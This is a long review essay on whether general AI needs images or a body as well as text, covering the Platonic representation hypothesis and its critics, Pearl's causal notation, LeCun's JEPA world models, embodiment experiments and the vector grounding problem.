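### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that as models grow and train on more data and tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever modality they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, text and images would be two sets of shadows cast by the same objects.

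Their mathematical argument starts with a simplified world, a sequence of events in which each event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. The best solution to that task gives two observations a and b a similarity equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. If sirens and fire engines occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.39. Since every event has one picture and one sentence, pictures of sirens and fire engines occur together exactly as often as sentences about them. A model of the pictures and a model of the sentences therefore end up with the same geometry.

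To test the idea on real models, the group used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. They gave each image to a vision model and its caption to a language model. For each pair, they listed the ten nearest neighbors in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. Three shared neighbors out of ten would score 0.3, and the final score is the average over all pairs. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbors with vision models, and they also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

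The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, so the lists shared fewer than two neighbors in ten on average. Random lists would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain. They also acknowledge that their simplified world is unrealistic. Text can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and an image can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech". The information that text and images share limits how far their agreement can rise.

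If the hypothesis holds, a language model could acquire some visual grounding without any images, and training on paired images and text might mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs. Leaving out images would then be a question of efficiency. But the same reasoning implies that images are good training data for a language model, since they are evidence about the same world, and Huh and colleagues recommend using them. Koepke and colleagues note that the reasoning supports leaving out text equally well.

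### Where the maps disagree

Koepke and colleagues suspected that 1,024 pairs were too few. In such a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only one other vehicle to match, so both models will pick it as the nearest neighbor. Among a million pairs, the models can make different but sensible choices, with the vision model finding a car photographed in the same pose and the language model finding a caption about the same make of car.

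The agreement score did collapse as the collection grew. For one vision model and one language model, it fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the bigger test was not simply too hard. When the comparison used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between text and images stayed steady. The models sort things into broadly the same kinds but arrange the members of each kind differently.

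Longer captions brought the language model closer to vision models, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing details do not seem to explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that agreement with vision models levels off among recent ones when they are ranked by reasoning and knowledge tests. The earlier trend toward greater agreement partly continues when they are ranked by tests closer to next-word prediction.

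In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) describe a different problem. Bigger models get higher similarity scores on some measures even when there is no real similarity. One reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The layers of a 32-layer model and a 12-layer model can be paired in 384 ways, each a chance for a high score by luck. To correct for this, the team shuffled the data so that captions went with the wrong images, recomputed the scores many times and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the maps disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbors remained, but Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighborhoods covered about 1% of a small collection, so this is the same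 broad agreement they found themselves.

Some researchers are less skeptical. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but acknowledges there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) cites work that translates between models from their geometry alone, without paired examples. Koepke and colleagues answer that such matching between images and text has worked only in restricted settings, such as datasets with 100 categories.

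These results count against the idea that learning from text and learning from images lead to the same result. They are weaker evidence against the idea that text is enough, because a generally intelligent system doesn't have to sort cars the way a vision model does. For most purposes, the make of a car matters more than its pose, though pose matters more when a robot is reaching for the door handle.

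### Concepts learned from word prediction

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a text-only model directly with people in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, using a dictionary in reverse. They gave Meta's LLaMA3-70B a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. It gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5% of the time with 24.

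The team then tried to mislead the model by pairing a description with a meaningless label and asking about the same description again. When that was the only example, the model repeated the label. As the team added correct examples for other concepts, the model increasingly gave the proper word instead. It was evidently using relations among the concepts, since none of the added examples mentioned the one it had to name.

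Xu and colleagues also compared the model's similarity judgments with people's. On a standard list of word pairs, its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, against 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. In another test, people had picked the odd one out of three pictures. Working from verbal descriptions, the model predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 43% for FastText and 33% for guessing. A perfect score was impossible because people don't always agree on the odd one out. The model still picked up a good part of how people see objects without having seen any, though it learned from text by people who had.

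### Proofs written in text

The most striking evidence for text in 2026 came from mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that he published the proof as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, instead of as a paper in English. The code ran to 17 million lines. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it, and the Lean community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks on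 all 175,187 files and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

A month earlier, AI models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ assignments to try, and under the hypothesis the running time of any method grows at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm in 14 million tokens of output, with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

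The result is purely theoretical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that on any input that would fit in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every assignment. Still, the result overturned an assumption that computer scientists had relied on for many other results.

Both problems can be stated in a few lines of text, and their answers are also text. Piantadosi and Hill's critics wanted evidence of inference as well as association, and a machine-checked proof is about as clear an example of inference as there is. The 3-SAT result is clearer evidence of what a model can do, because Alpöge contributed his own ideas to the Riemann proof.

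Neither result shows that a model can get this far without training on images. Anthropic's statement about the 3-SAT algorithm gives the date, the number of tokens and the lack of human input, but does not describe the model's training data. Both companies have sold models that accept images for years, so these models were probably trained on images too. If so, the results show that these tasks did not require image input, but not whether training on images improved the models' reasoning. A comparable proof from a model trained only on text would be much stronger evidence, but text-only models such as GLM-5.3 perform well below the leading models.

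### Is mathematics a special case?

The obvious objection is that mathematics suits a text model unusually well. A prime number can be defined completely in words, while a recipe leaves out how the dough feels. Lean can also check a proof without any observation of the world, so a model can make a million attempts and learn from every one. There is no comparable check for whether a nurse has turned a patient comfortably.

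The objection is right about the limits of the evidence, but mathematics is closer to seeing than it sounds. Mathematicians often draw, and many describe their thinking in spatial terms. Alongside its 3-SAT result, OpenAI announced one on the Kakeya conjecture, which is about the size of sets containing a line segment in every direction and is usually introduced with a picture of a turning needle. Fei-Fei Li argues that people build the rest of their thinking on spatial intelligence. That may be true of people, but a model can evidently do some spatial reasoning in symbols.

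Much other work resembles mathematics in the relevant ways. Programmers write text and run tests to check whether it works, and AI research is largely programming. Someone who defines AGI by work of this kind can reasonably treat the proofs as strong evidence that AGI doesn't need visual input. The evidence is weaker for work that depends more on things nobody has written down. A doctor who relies on a text-only system has to describe the patient's rash to it, so the description limits the quality of the answer.

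## The case that seeing is not enough without acting

A doctor examining a rash often presses on it, because some rashes fade under pressure and others, including the kind that can accompany meningitis, do not. A photograph may not show the difference. A vision-language model with the photograph is better off than a text-only model with a description, but neither can press on the rash. Some researchers think this shared inability to act matters more than the difference between the two models, because people learn how the world works largely by doing things to it and noticing what happens. If they are right, adding vision is a smaller step toward AGI than it seems.

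### Watching and intervening

Two identical sealed boxes, one full of books and the other empty, look the same in every photograph. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the left box is the full one will still be 50% sure after a thousand photographs, but can find out by pushing it. The full box, at 20 kilograms, might need about 60 newtons of force to slide across the floor, and the empty one less than 2, so a push of 20 newtons would move only the empty box.

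The learner could do just as well by watching a video of someone else pushing the boxes as by pushing them itself. But there may be no such video, and even plenty of video can mislead, because people have reasons for what they do.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation for this problem. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases where X ordinarily happens. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone makes X happen, regardless of its usual causes. Suppose a camera records cooks lifting 1,000 pans off a stove. The cooks usually know which pans are hot and mostly wear a glove for those.

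| Pan | Hand | Lifts | Burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Gloved | 450 | 45 |
| Hot | Bare | 50 | 40 |
| Cold | Gloved | 50 | 0 |
| Cold | Bare | 450 | 0 |

Suppose a set of videos shows people lifting pans 500 times with gloves and 500 times with bare hands. Hot and cold pans look alike on video, so the footage shows gloves and burns but not which pans are hot. If 45 of the gloved lifts (9%) and 40 of the bare-handed lifts (8%) end in a burn, a system that learned from these videos would conclude that gloves slightly increase the risk of burns.

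Now make the cooks wear gloves for every pan. Half the pans are hot, and a gloved hand on a hot pan burns 10% of the time, so P(burn | do(glove)) is 5%. If every cook lifts every pan bare-handed, P(burn | do(bare hand)) is half of 80%, or 40%. Gloves prevent seven burns in eight. With z standing for the pan's temperature, the two quantities are

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

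where each sum runs over hot and cold. Only the last factor differs. In the video, 90% of the gloved pans are hot, while a cook who wears gloves for everything lifts hot pans only half the time. (The second formula works here because temperature is the only thing that affects both the choice of glove and the risk of a burn.)

This supports the case for acting but also limits it. An observer could measure everything in the second formula, so a camera that also recorded temperature could reveal what gloves do without anyone changing their habits. Acting is also not enough by itself, because a robot that copied the cooks would collect the same misleading record. To avoid this, the robot would have to choose its actions for reasons unrelated to the hidden cause, as a toddler does when dropping everything within reach.

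A language model can also learn from people's interventions. Cookbooks recommend oven gloves, and medical journals report trials in which doctors assigned treatments at random. The argument for acting is therefore strongest where nobody has run the experiment or recorded the result.

### Spiegel's argument against multimodal AGI

The most direct argument against multimodal models as a route to AGI is *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University. He argues in four steps that building a general system by adding one modality to another is "sure to fail in the near term".

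He starts with the kinds of problem a general intelligence has to solve. Two people can play a whole game of Othello, in which players flip each other's discs, with pencil and paper. Nobody can sweep a floor that way. Some problems, in Spiegel's view, can't be turned into the manipulation of symbols, and solving them takes an understanding of the physical world that goes beyond what people can say about it. This counts most heavily against text-only models. Vision-language models partly escape, since a picture of a dirty floor is not a description of one, but they still answer in words. (How much that matters depends on whether AGI has to include physical tasks.)

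Spiegel's second step is that training on next-token prediction rewards whatever makes the next token easiest to guess, which may not be an understanding of the world. Researchers trained a transformer on sequences of legal Othello moves and found that they could read the position of the discs from its internal vectors, which looked like evidence of a world model. But a later analysis found that the network relied on rules of thumb about the order of moves, some of which fail in certain games. Spiegel suspects that language models work the same way. People reject "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges are. A model could reject it by learning, as a matter of grammar, which nouns can go on each side of "is in".

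This objection applies to every model that learns mainly by predicting text, including native vision-language models whose developers score only the text tokens. But it's weaker than it looks. A model with a vocabulary of 10,000 nouns could memorize size comparisons for 100 million ordered pairs, or it could learn roughly how big each thing is, which takes only 10,000 sizes. If training favors whatever is easiest to learn, it should sometimes favor the sizes. The text-only model that Huang and colleagues trained was good at comparing sizes, although we can't tell from that which method it used.

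Only the third step is aimed specifically at systems that join separately trained modalities. Early methods, such as CLIP's, pushed the vectors for a picture and its caption towards the same point, even though one picture can have many good captions and one instruction can lead to many different movements. Newer systems put everything into one shared space but rely on a separate decoder to fill in the details of each kind of output. One decoder might turn the vector for a cup into a word and another might turn it into a grip, with no guarantee that both fit the same cup. Spiegel concludes that meaning ends up scattered and possibly inconsistent.

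This criticism applies to late-fusion models but mostly not to a native model like the one Wu and colleagues trained, because a single network handles both text and images. Spiegel's own proposal is similar in one respect, since he wants one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. So this step favors native training over late fusion and doesn't support text-only models.

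Finally, Spiegel argues that current models copy human concepts without learning how to form new ones. People refined their concepts over hundreds of thousands of years, and the models train only on the results. The argument applies to every model trained on human writing or pictures, including text-only models. It is less persuasive now than it was in 2025, because the 3-SAT result shows that a system trained on human data can produce important ideas that weren't in that data. Spiegel could answer that people had already defined the problem, and that forming a durable concept from a few examples is a different skill from searching for an algorithm.

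### From the radio to the dinner table

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) presents an older version of the view, which sorts learners by what they experience. It describes five "World Scopes": small annotated collections of text, the text of the whole internet, perception, embodiment and social life. Its slogans are that nobody can learn language from the radio, from a television or alone. On this scale, a vision-language model has reached perception but not embodiment or social life.

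"Experience Grounds Language" shows what each level of experience adds by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with the internet's text may know that oranges and baseballs both roll. One that can also see may notice how easily each deforms, but it will probably misjudge the force involved, because people treat baseballs much more roughly. A learner that has held all three knows that the orange and the baseball have similar weight and texture, and that the orange and the banana both have a peel and are good to eat. At the social level, a walker who sees the word "BULL" painted on a fence has to work out that somebody wrote it to warn of a bull on the other side.

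Some of Bisk and colleagues' expectations have aged badly. They thought that a system with endless video would still probably fail to say whether a paper or a ceramic plate makes a better frisbee, since it had never thrown either. But people have written a great deal about plates, frisbees and lift, and a model can combine what they wrote. They also thought that training on text was reaching diminishing returns, and language models have improved greatly since. The levels are still a useful list of kinds of experience, but they work less well as a sequence because a learner can skip some, as a blind child does in touching and talking without ever seeing.

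Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that even abstract planning has to respect physical limits, because a planner can't call a route feasible without knowing how much headroom there is and whether the floor will hold. They also argue that we know which shade of banana is ripe enough to eat only because people ate bananas of that shade and were fine. That is true, but the rest of us can rely on those people's word without testing it ourselves.

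AGI has no agreed test, so a system will count as AGI only when enough experts think it does. Tan and Jaiswal's main claim is that most experts won't be persuaded until a system has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in ordinary, uncontrolled surroundings. They may be right about the experts, but a system could have general intelligence before it convinced anyone. Their argument is therefore better evidence of how people will recognize AGI than of what AGI needs.

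Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, call embodied AI the necessary next step towards AGI. They want agents that keep learning from their own experience, while current models mostly learn from a fixed, shuffled dataset. An agent with several senses would also link them on its own. When a glass breaks in front of it, the sight and the sound arrive together, whereas the developers of a vision-language model have to gather matching pictures and captions. But Paolo and colleagues define embodiment very broadly, and their examples include a router that senses the traffic on a telecommunications network and adapts to it. By that definition, an agent has to interact with its environment but does not need limbs.

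### LeCun's world models

LeCun agrees that machines need to predict the effects of their actions, but he thinks they can learn most of this by watching. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) write that babies learn "almost entirely by observation". Infants grasp that hidden objects still exist at between two and six months, and begin to understand gravity and inertia at about ten months. They learn a little by trial and error, but people imagine most outcomes instead of trying them. That is why Tan and Jaiswal list LeCun among the researchers who don't treat a body as necessary.

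He published his proposal in 2022. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts where those actions would lead, and a cost module scores the result. Part of the cost is built in and works like pain or hunger, while another part learns to predict future costs. The actor then searches for the sequence with the lowest expected cost, so the system tests actions by simulating them before it acts. In Pearl's notation, the world model has to estimate P(next state | do(action)).

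For the world model, LeCun favors the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns a video into vectors, the training procedure hides some patches, and a second network predicts the vectors of the hidden patches. He wants machines to predict this abstract summary instead of pixels.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a model can learn from watching. The team at Meta, which included LeCun, trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video with no record of anyone's actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings that included the actions. To plan, the system predicts a vector for the result of each of several sequences of actions, and chooses the sequence whose vector is closest to that of a goal image. It could direct robot arms to pick up and place objects in two laboratories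 that had supplied none of its training data. The system trained on more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of recorded action, which fits LeCun's view of babies well. But it also needed the robot recordings, and picking things up is a small part of what people do with their hands.

Predicting vectors also takes much less computation than predicting pixels. *From Generation to Simulation*, a 2026 survey, reports that planning with this system takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a model that generates video. A drawback, according to the survey, is that people can't look at the vectors and see what the system has predicted.

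In *H-JEPA* (October 2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues from LeCun's company and New York University stacked several of these models and trained each level to predict further ahead than the one below. In a simulated maze with a four-legged walker, the top level tracked the walker's position but not the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. The top level planned a rough route and passed the first steps to the level below as goals. The walker reached its destination in 73% of trials with three levels and 18% with one.

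Zhang and colleagues' experiment on real robot video shows the limits of watching more clearly. The room, lighting and objects changed from clip to clip, and a model trained only on prediction was useless for planning. The training required each vector to be predictable from earlier ones and the vectors to be well spread out across the data. A model can satisfy both requirements by encoding which room it is looking at, since the room stays the same throughout a clip and differs between clips. The arm is harder to predict, so the model did not encode it. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a second training task, inferring the action that led from one state to the next. Planning then worked, and a second level improved it further. They measured planning by comparing the arm's planned path with a human operator's, and have not yet tried the system on a physical robot.

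The failed model had received the actions as input, so having them in the data was not enough. The training also had to make the model use them. But the model never had to choose an action itself, because it learned from recordings of robots steered by people. These results support the idea that a learner needs information about actions, but they are much weaker evidence that it has to act itself.

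LeCun's company raised $1.03 billion in a round announced in March, but in early June it had about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun told an audience in Paris that its video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen, The Next Web reports. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes newer work by LeCun and colleagues on a world model that can respond, while it plans, to surprises such as an object that weighs less than expected. As with the empty box, a system can detect the difference only after something has pushed or lifted the object.

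### What a body contributes

In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, the preprint of a paper published in *Neuron* in April 2026, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of embodiment. External embodiment, which most robotics researchers work on, is interaction with the world. Internal embodiment is the monitoring of one's own states, such as hunger, temperature and fatigue. They argue that internal embodiment is more than an extra sense, because an animal has to keep those states within narrow limits to stay alive.

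One proposal is to give AI systems an equivalent of the body's internal signals. It would not have to copy biology, according to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’* It could be a set of lasting signals for things like uncertainty and processing load, which would shape what the system does. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, adds that such a system might hold back an answer or look for more information instead of guessing. The idea is plausible but remains a proposal, and a text-only model could also have a signal for uncertainty, since that needs no physical body.

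Kadambi and colleagues' evidence that current models lack something comes from a classic test of perception, in which a few dots mark the joints of a moving person. People see the person at once, but several leading models did not, and one called the dots a constellation. Even the best of them failed when the image was rotated by 20 degrees. UCLA Health attributes the human ability to a lifetime of moving around, but also mentions that newborns, who have hardly moved, can recognize these figures too. Kadambi and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better than Gemini 2.0, though neither model has a body.

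Some areas of the brain are active both when a person performs an action and when that person watches someone else perform it, so one theory is that we may understand a reaching hand by silently rehearsing the reach ourselves. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this theory with people born with missing or severely shortened arms, who have no reach of their own to rehearse. In eight experiments, they perceived, predicted and remembered other people's hand and arm movements about as well as participants with typical arms. They also tended to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its true position unless that would put it in an awkward posture, a small bias that researchers had taken as a sign of rehearsal.

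That is strong evidence that people can understand an action by sight without being able to perform it. But it doesn't show that a creature that had never acted could do the same, since these people had been moving and handling things in other ways all their lives.

In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness and, as it moved, pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked stretched out their paws when they approached a surface and avoided a steep drop. The kittens that had ridden did neither reliably. Paolo and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that interaction is vital to cognitive ability.

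The passengers failed at using their eyes to guide their movements, the one thing they had had no chance to practice, and they behaved normally after two days of moving freely in the light. The experiment is good evidence that an animal has to act to learn to act by sight, but it provides little evidence about recognizing objects and less about reasoning. The quick recovery also fits Assran and colleagues' robot results, in which a short period of action was enough after a great deal of watching.

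### Agents that act in software

Defenders of text-only models can accept much of this and reply that language models already act without sight. A coding agent changes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. When it deletes a line to test whether a crash goes away, it intervenes in Pearl's sense, and it can do this thousands of times, undoing the change after each attempt. The proofs of 2026 benefited from similar feedback, since Lean checks whether each attempt worked.

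Some advocates of embodiment define it in ways that allow this. Tan and Jaiswal include virtual environments, and Paolo and colleagues expect future personal assistants to be embodied agents "within a symbolic realm". Bisk and colleagues are stricter and hold that a learner hasn't reached the level of embodiment if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. That rules out a learner that only plays a board game, but probably not an agent with access to the open internet.

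Miller (2025) counters in *An Eye for an ’I’*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, that an agent can exist in a limited world, such as a simple game, but its agency is then limited too. One of the thesis's own examples could support this claim. A system that had learned the video game Breakout struggled when someone moved the paddle slightly up the screen, while human players adapted almost at once.

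Debugging teaches an agent about software, but it can't reveal what is in a sealed box. It might still teach the generally useful habit of testing guesses, though it is unclear how far that habit carries over from programs to physical objects.

A model can also act without learning anything lasting from the results. A person who burns a hand remembers it, but when a coding agent discovers that a command deletes files, the discovery normally stays in the text of that session and the model's weights do not change. Developers can change the weights by training the model on the results of many such attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. A text-only model trained this way has learned from the consequences of its own actions, which a vision-language model trained only to caption photographs has not.

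## Whether images connect words to the world

When a text-only model writes that dogs bark, a reader knows which animals the sentence is about, but it is less clear whether anything inside the model is about those animals. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) argue that photographs of dogs would not supply this connection on their own, and that some text-only models may already have it. If they are right, the common assumption that images supply the connection is a weaker reason to think vision-language models are closer to real understanding.

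### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. Many AI programs of the time stored facts as symbols and rearranged them by rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes, so the meaning seemed to come entirely from the people who wrote and read the symbols. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, where looking up one word leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks English might work out the meanings, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but a learner with no first language could never get started.

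Harnad's solution was to connect some basic symbols to the senses and build the rest out of them. A child who can pick out horses and stripes can learn from one sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognize a zebra the first time they see one.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering in one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an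 expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus has had access only to the expressions.

The bear example no longer works well as a test. Chatbots give sensible advice about bears because people have written so much about bears, so the octopus may have failed because it had seen too little text. The chatbots' success doesn't refute the claim that even a good answer would not be *about* bears. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data included more than text.

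Pictures seem to help in both thought experiments. A drawing of a horse beside the Chinese word for "horse" would give the learner a way out of the circle of definitions, and a camera on the island would let the octopus match "bear" with the animal. But the illustrated dictionary works because the learner already knows what a drawing of a horse depicts. A vision-language model receives the drawing as a list of numbers, and something still has to connect those numbers to horses.

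### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière first posted their paper in April 2023 and published a revised version in February 2026. They call the modern form of Harnad's puzzle the vector grounding problem, because neural networks compute with vectors. They think part of the confusion comes from using "grounding" for five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
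|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it represents | The vector for "dog" and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or movement representations in the same system | "Dog" and an image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Two people checking that they mean the same by "dog" |
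| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Dog" and a database entry about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects a word to things outside the system and its conversations, such as actual dogs. When a vision-language model links the word "dog" to an image of a dog, it links one vector to another, which doesn't explain what makes the image vector about dogs. The rule that converted the text-only model's vector for "fox" into an image-only model's vector would work just as well if neither vector were about foxes. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's solution has the same gap. If an image is about dogs because it resembles them, then the resemblance grounds the image, and the link between word and image adds nothing to that grounding.

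Their objection to relational grounding bears on Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning lies mostly in the relations among concepts. Many networks of concepts hang together without contradiction, so something else must pick out the one that fits our world. A railway map showing four stations in a line would also fit four beads on a string, and nothing in the map's layout decides between them. (Words such as "and" and "or" may be an exception, because the inferences they allow seem to be all there is to their meaning.)

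The same problem affects Anders Søgaard's proposal to make progress on grounding by matching a language model's vectors for words with a vision model's vectors for objects. Eichholtz (2023), in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, disputes that this would capture reference. Even a perfect match would show only that the two sets of vectors have the same layout.

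### Recording whole lives

The 2023 version of the paper uses a thought experiment to separate sensory richness from reference. In it, millions of people receive an implant at birth, called a sensorigraph, that records everything they see, hear and feel, and every movement they make. Developers cut the recordings into clips of perhaps five seconds and train a network, the S-model, to predict each clip from those before it. The S-model can then continue anyone's stream of experience so convincingly that nobody can tell its output from a real recording.

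The S-model's word for "football" would have links to the sight of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the movement of the leg. No system could have more sensorimotor grounding. Yet the S-model learned as a text-only language model does, by predicting the next item in a sequence that people had produced. It never touched a football, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these links do not by themselves make its states refer to footballs.

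They still expect the S-model to speak better than a language model, because its data holds far more information about the world. They place text-only models, vision-language models and the S-model on one scale, ranked by how much information their data carries, with no sharp break where images are added.

### What reference requires

Their own account borrows from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a mental state is about by what the state is for. The account has two requirements.

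A state that represents something must carry information about that thing. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But every effect carries information about its cause, so this requirement alone would make almost everything a representation. Smoke also can't be mistaken, even when a stage machine makes it without a fire.

The state must therefore also have a history that gave it the function of carrying that information. Some neurons in the visual cortex fire when an edge is in view, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful. In the Kanizsa illusion, three black discs with wedges cut out make people see a white triangle whose edges are not there. The neurons fire anyway, and this counts as an error because their function is to detect edges.

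On this account, text can meet the information requirement. People who write about dogs have mostly met dogs, so the patterns in their sentences depend on what dogs are like. This connection is indirect, as many of ours are. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to someone who handled it. A language model would be one more link in that chain.

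The learning history is harder to supply, because training a model to predict text does not penalize falsehoods that are common in that text. If thousands of web pages repeat the myth that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, a model does well in training by predicting it.

Training on human feedback can change this. Raters might see two answers to a question about the Great Wall, one repeating the myth and one correcting it, and rank the correct answer higher because their instructions tell them to value accuracy. Developers train a second network to predict such rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Repeating the myth now lowers the score, so training favors internal states that help the model get the facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that those states thereby acquire the function of tracking the world. They can have this function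 even if the model is often wrong, just as a prey animal's alarm represents predators even though it often goes off when none are there.

They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in a few restricted domains, such as board games. Keeping track of the board helps a network predict the next legal move, so training could give some of its states the function of tracking the board. The Othello network that Spiegel criticized is a weak example because it relies on rules of thumb.

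### Why a picture model may do worse

Coelho Mollo and Millière then conclude that the image encoder CLIP is a poor candidate for reference, even though, unlike a text-only model, it has processed many pictures of dogs. Its training rewarded it for matching each image with the caption that came with it. If a website had labeled a photograph of a husky "wolf", training would have rewarded CLIP for matching the husky with "wolf". They think a text-only model trained on feedback about truth would be a better candidate.

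They make a similar argument about robots. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model broke a spoken request into steps the robot could carry out, but nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded. Connecting it to a robot therefore did not connect its words any better to the world. By the same reasoning, attaching an image encoder to a frozen language model would not change what the language model's own states refer to.

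In a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out vision-language-action models, which extend vision-language models to output robot movements. Developers train these models on images, instructions and movements together, so some internal states are kept because they help the robot bring about a particular result. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this a real change because the learning now depends on what happens in the world.

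### Does the contrast hold up?

A photograph of a dog has a closer link to the dog than a sentence about it does, because light from the dog formed the pattern on the camera's sensor, while anyone can type "dog" with no dog nearby. The 2023 version of the paper concedes that images may give more direct access to some properties, such as shape. By the paper's standard, though, this only strengthens the information link and doesn't give the model's states a function.

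The verdict on CLIP is more doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. Since most captions are accurate, a state in CLIP that responds to dogs helps it match dog photographs with dog captions, and training strengthens the state for that reason. The brain's edge detectors seem to have a similar history, and nobody graded them for truth either. If predicting legal moves can give a network's states the job of tracking a game board, matching captions could presumably give CLIP's states the job of tracking dogs.

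Defenders could answer that CLIP's states track only pixel patterns that tend to go with the word "dog". But animals raise the same difficulty. A frog snaps at flies and also at small dark dots that an experimenter moves past it, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether its brain represents flies or dots. Anyone who holds that the frog's brain represents flies needs a reason to deny that CLIP's states represent dogs.

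The comparison is also uneven because it sets a finished chatbot against CLIP, which often serves as one part of a larger model. Developers now tune chatbots for factual accuracy, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, and nearly all the leading chatbots accept images. A vision-language model tuned this way has the same claim to reference as a tuned text-only model, so the surprising contrast disappears.

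The vision-language model may even have a better claim to refer to things in the world. Raters who can see a photograph can check whether the dog in it is carrying a red ball, and their ratings reward the model for tracking that particular dog. A text-only model can be right about dogs in general, but it needs someone to describe any particular dog that nobody has written about. Images could still be neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, but that would give text-only models no advantage.

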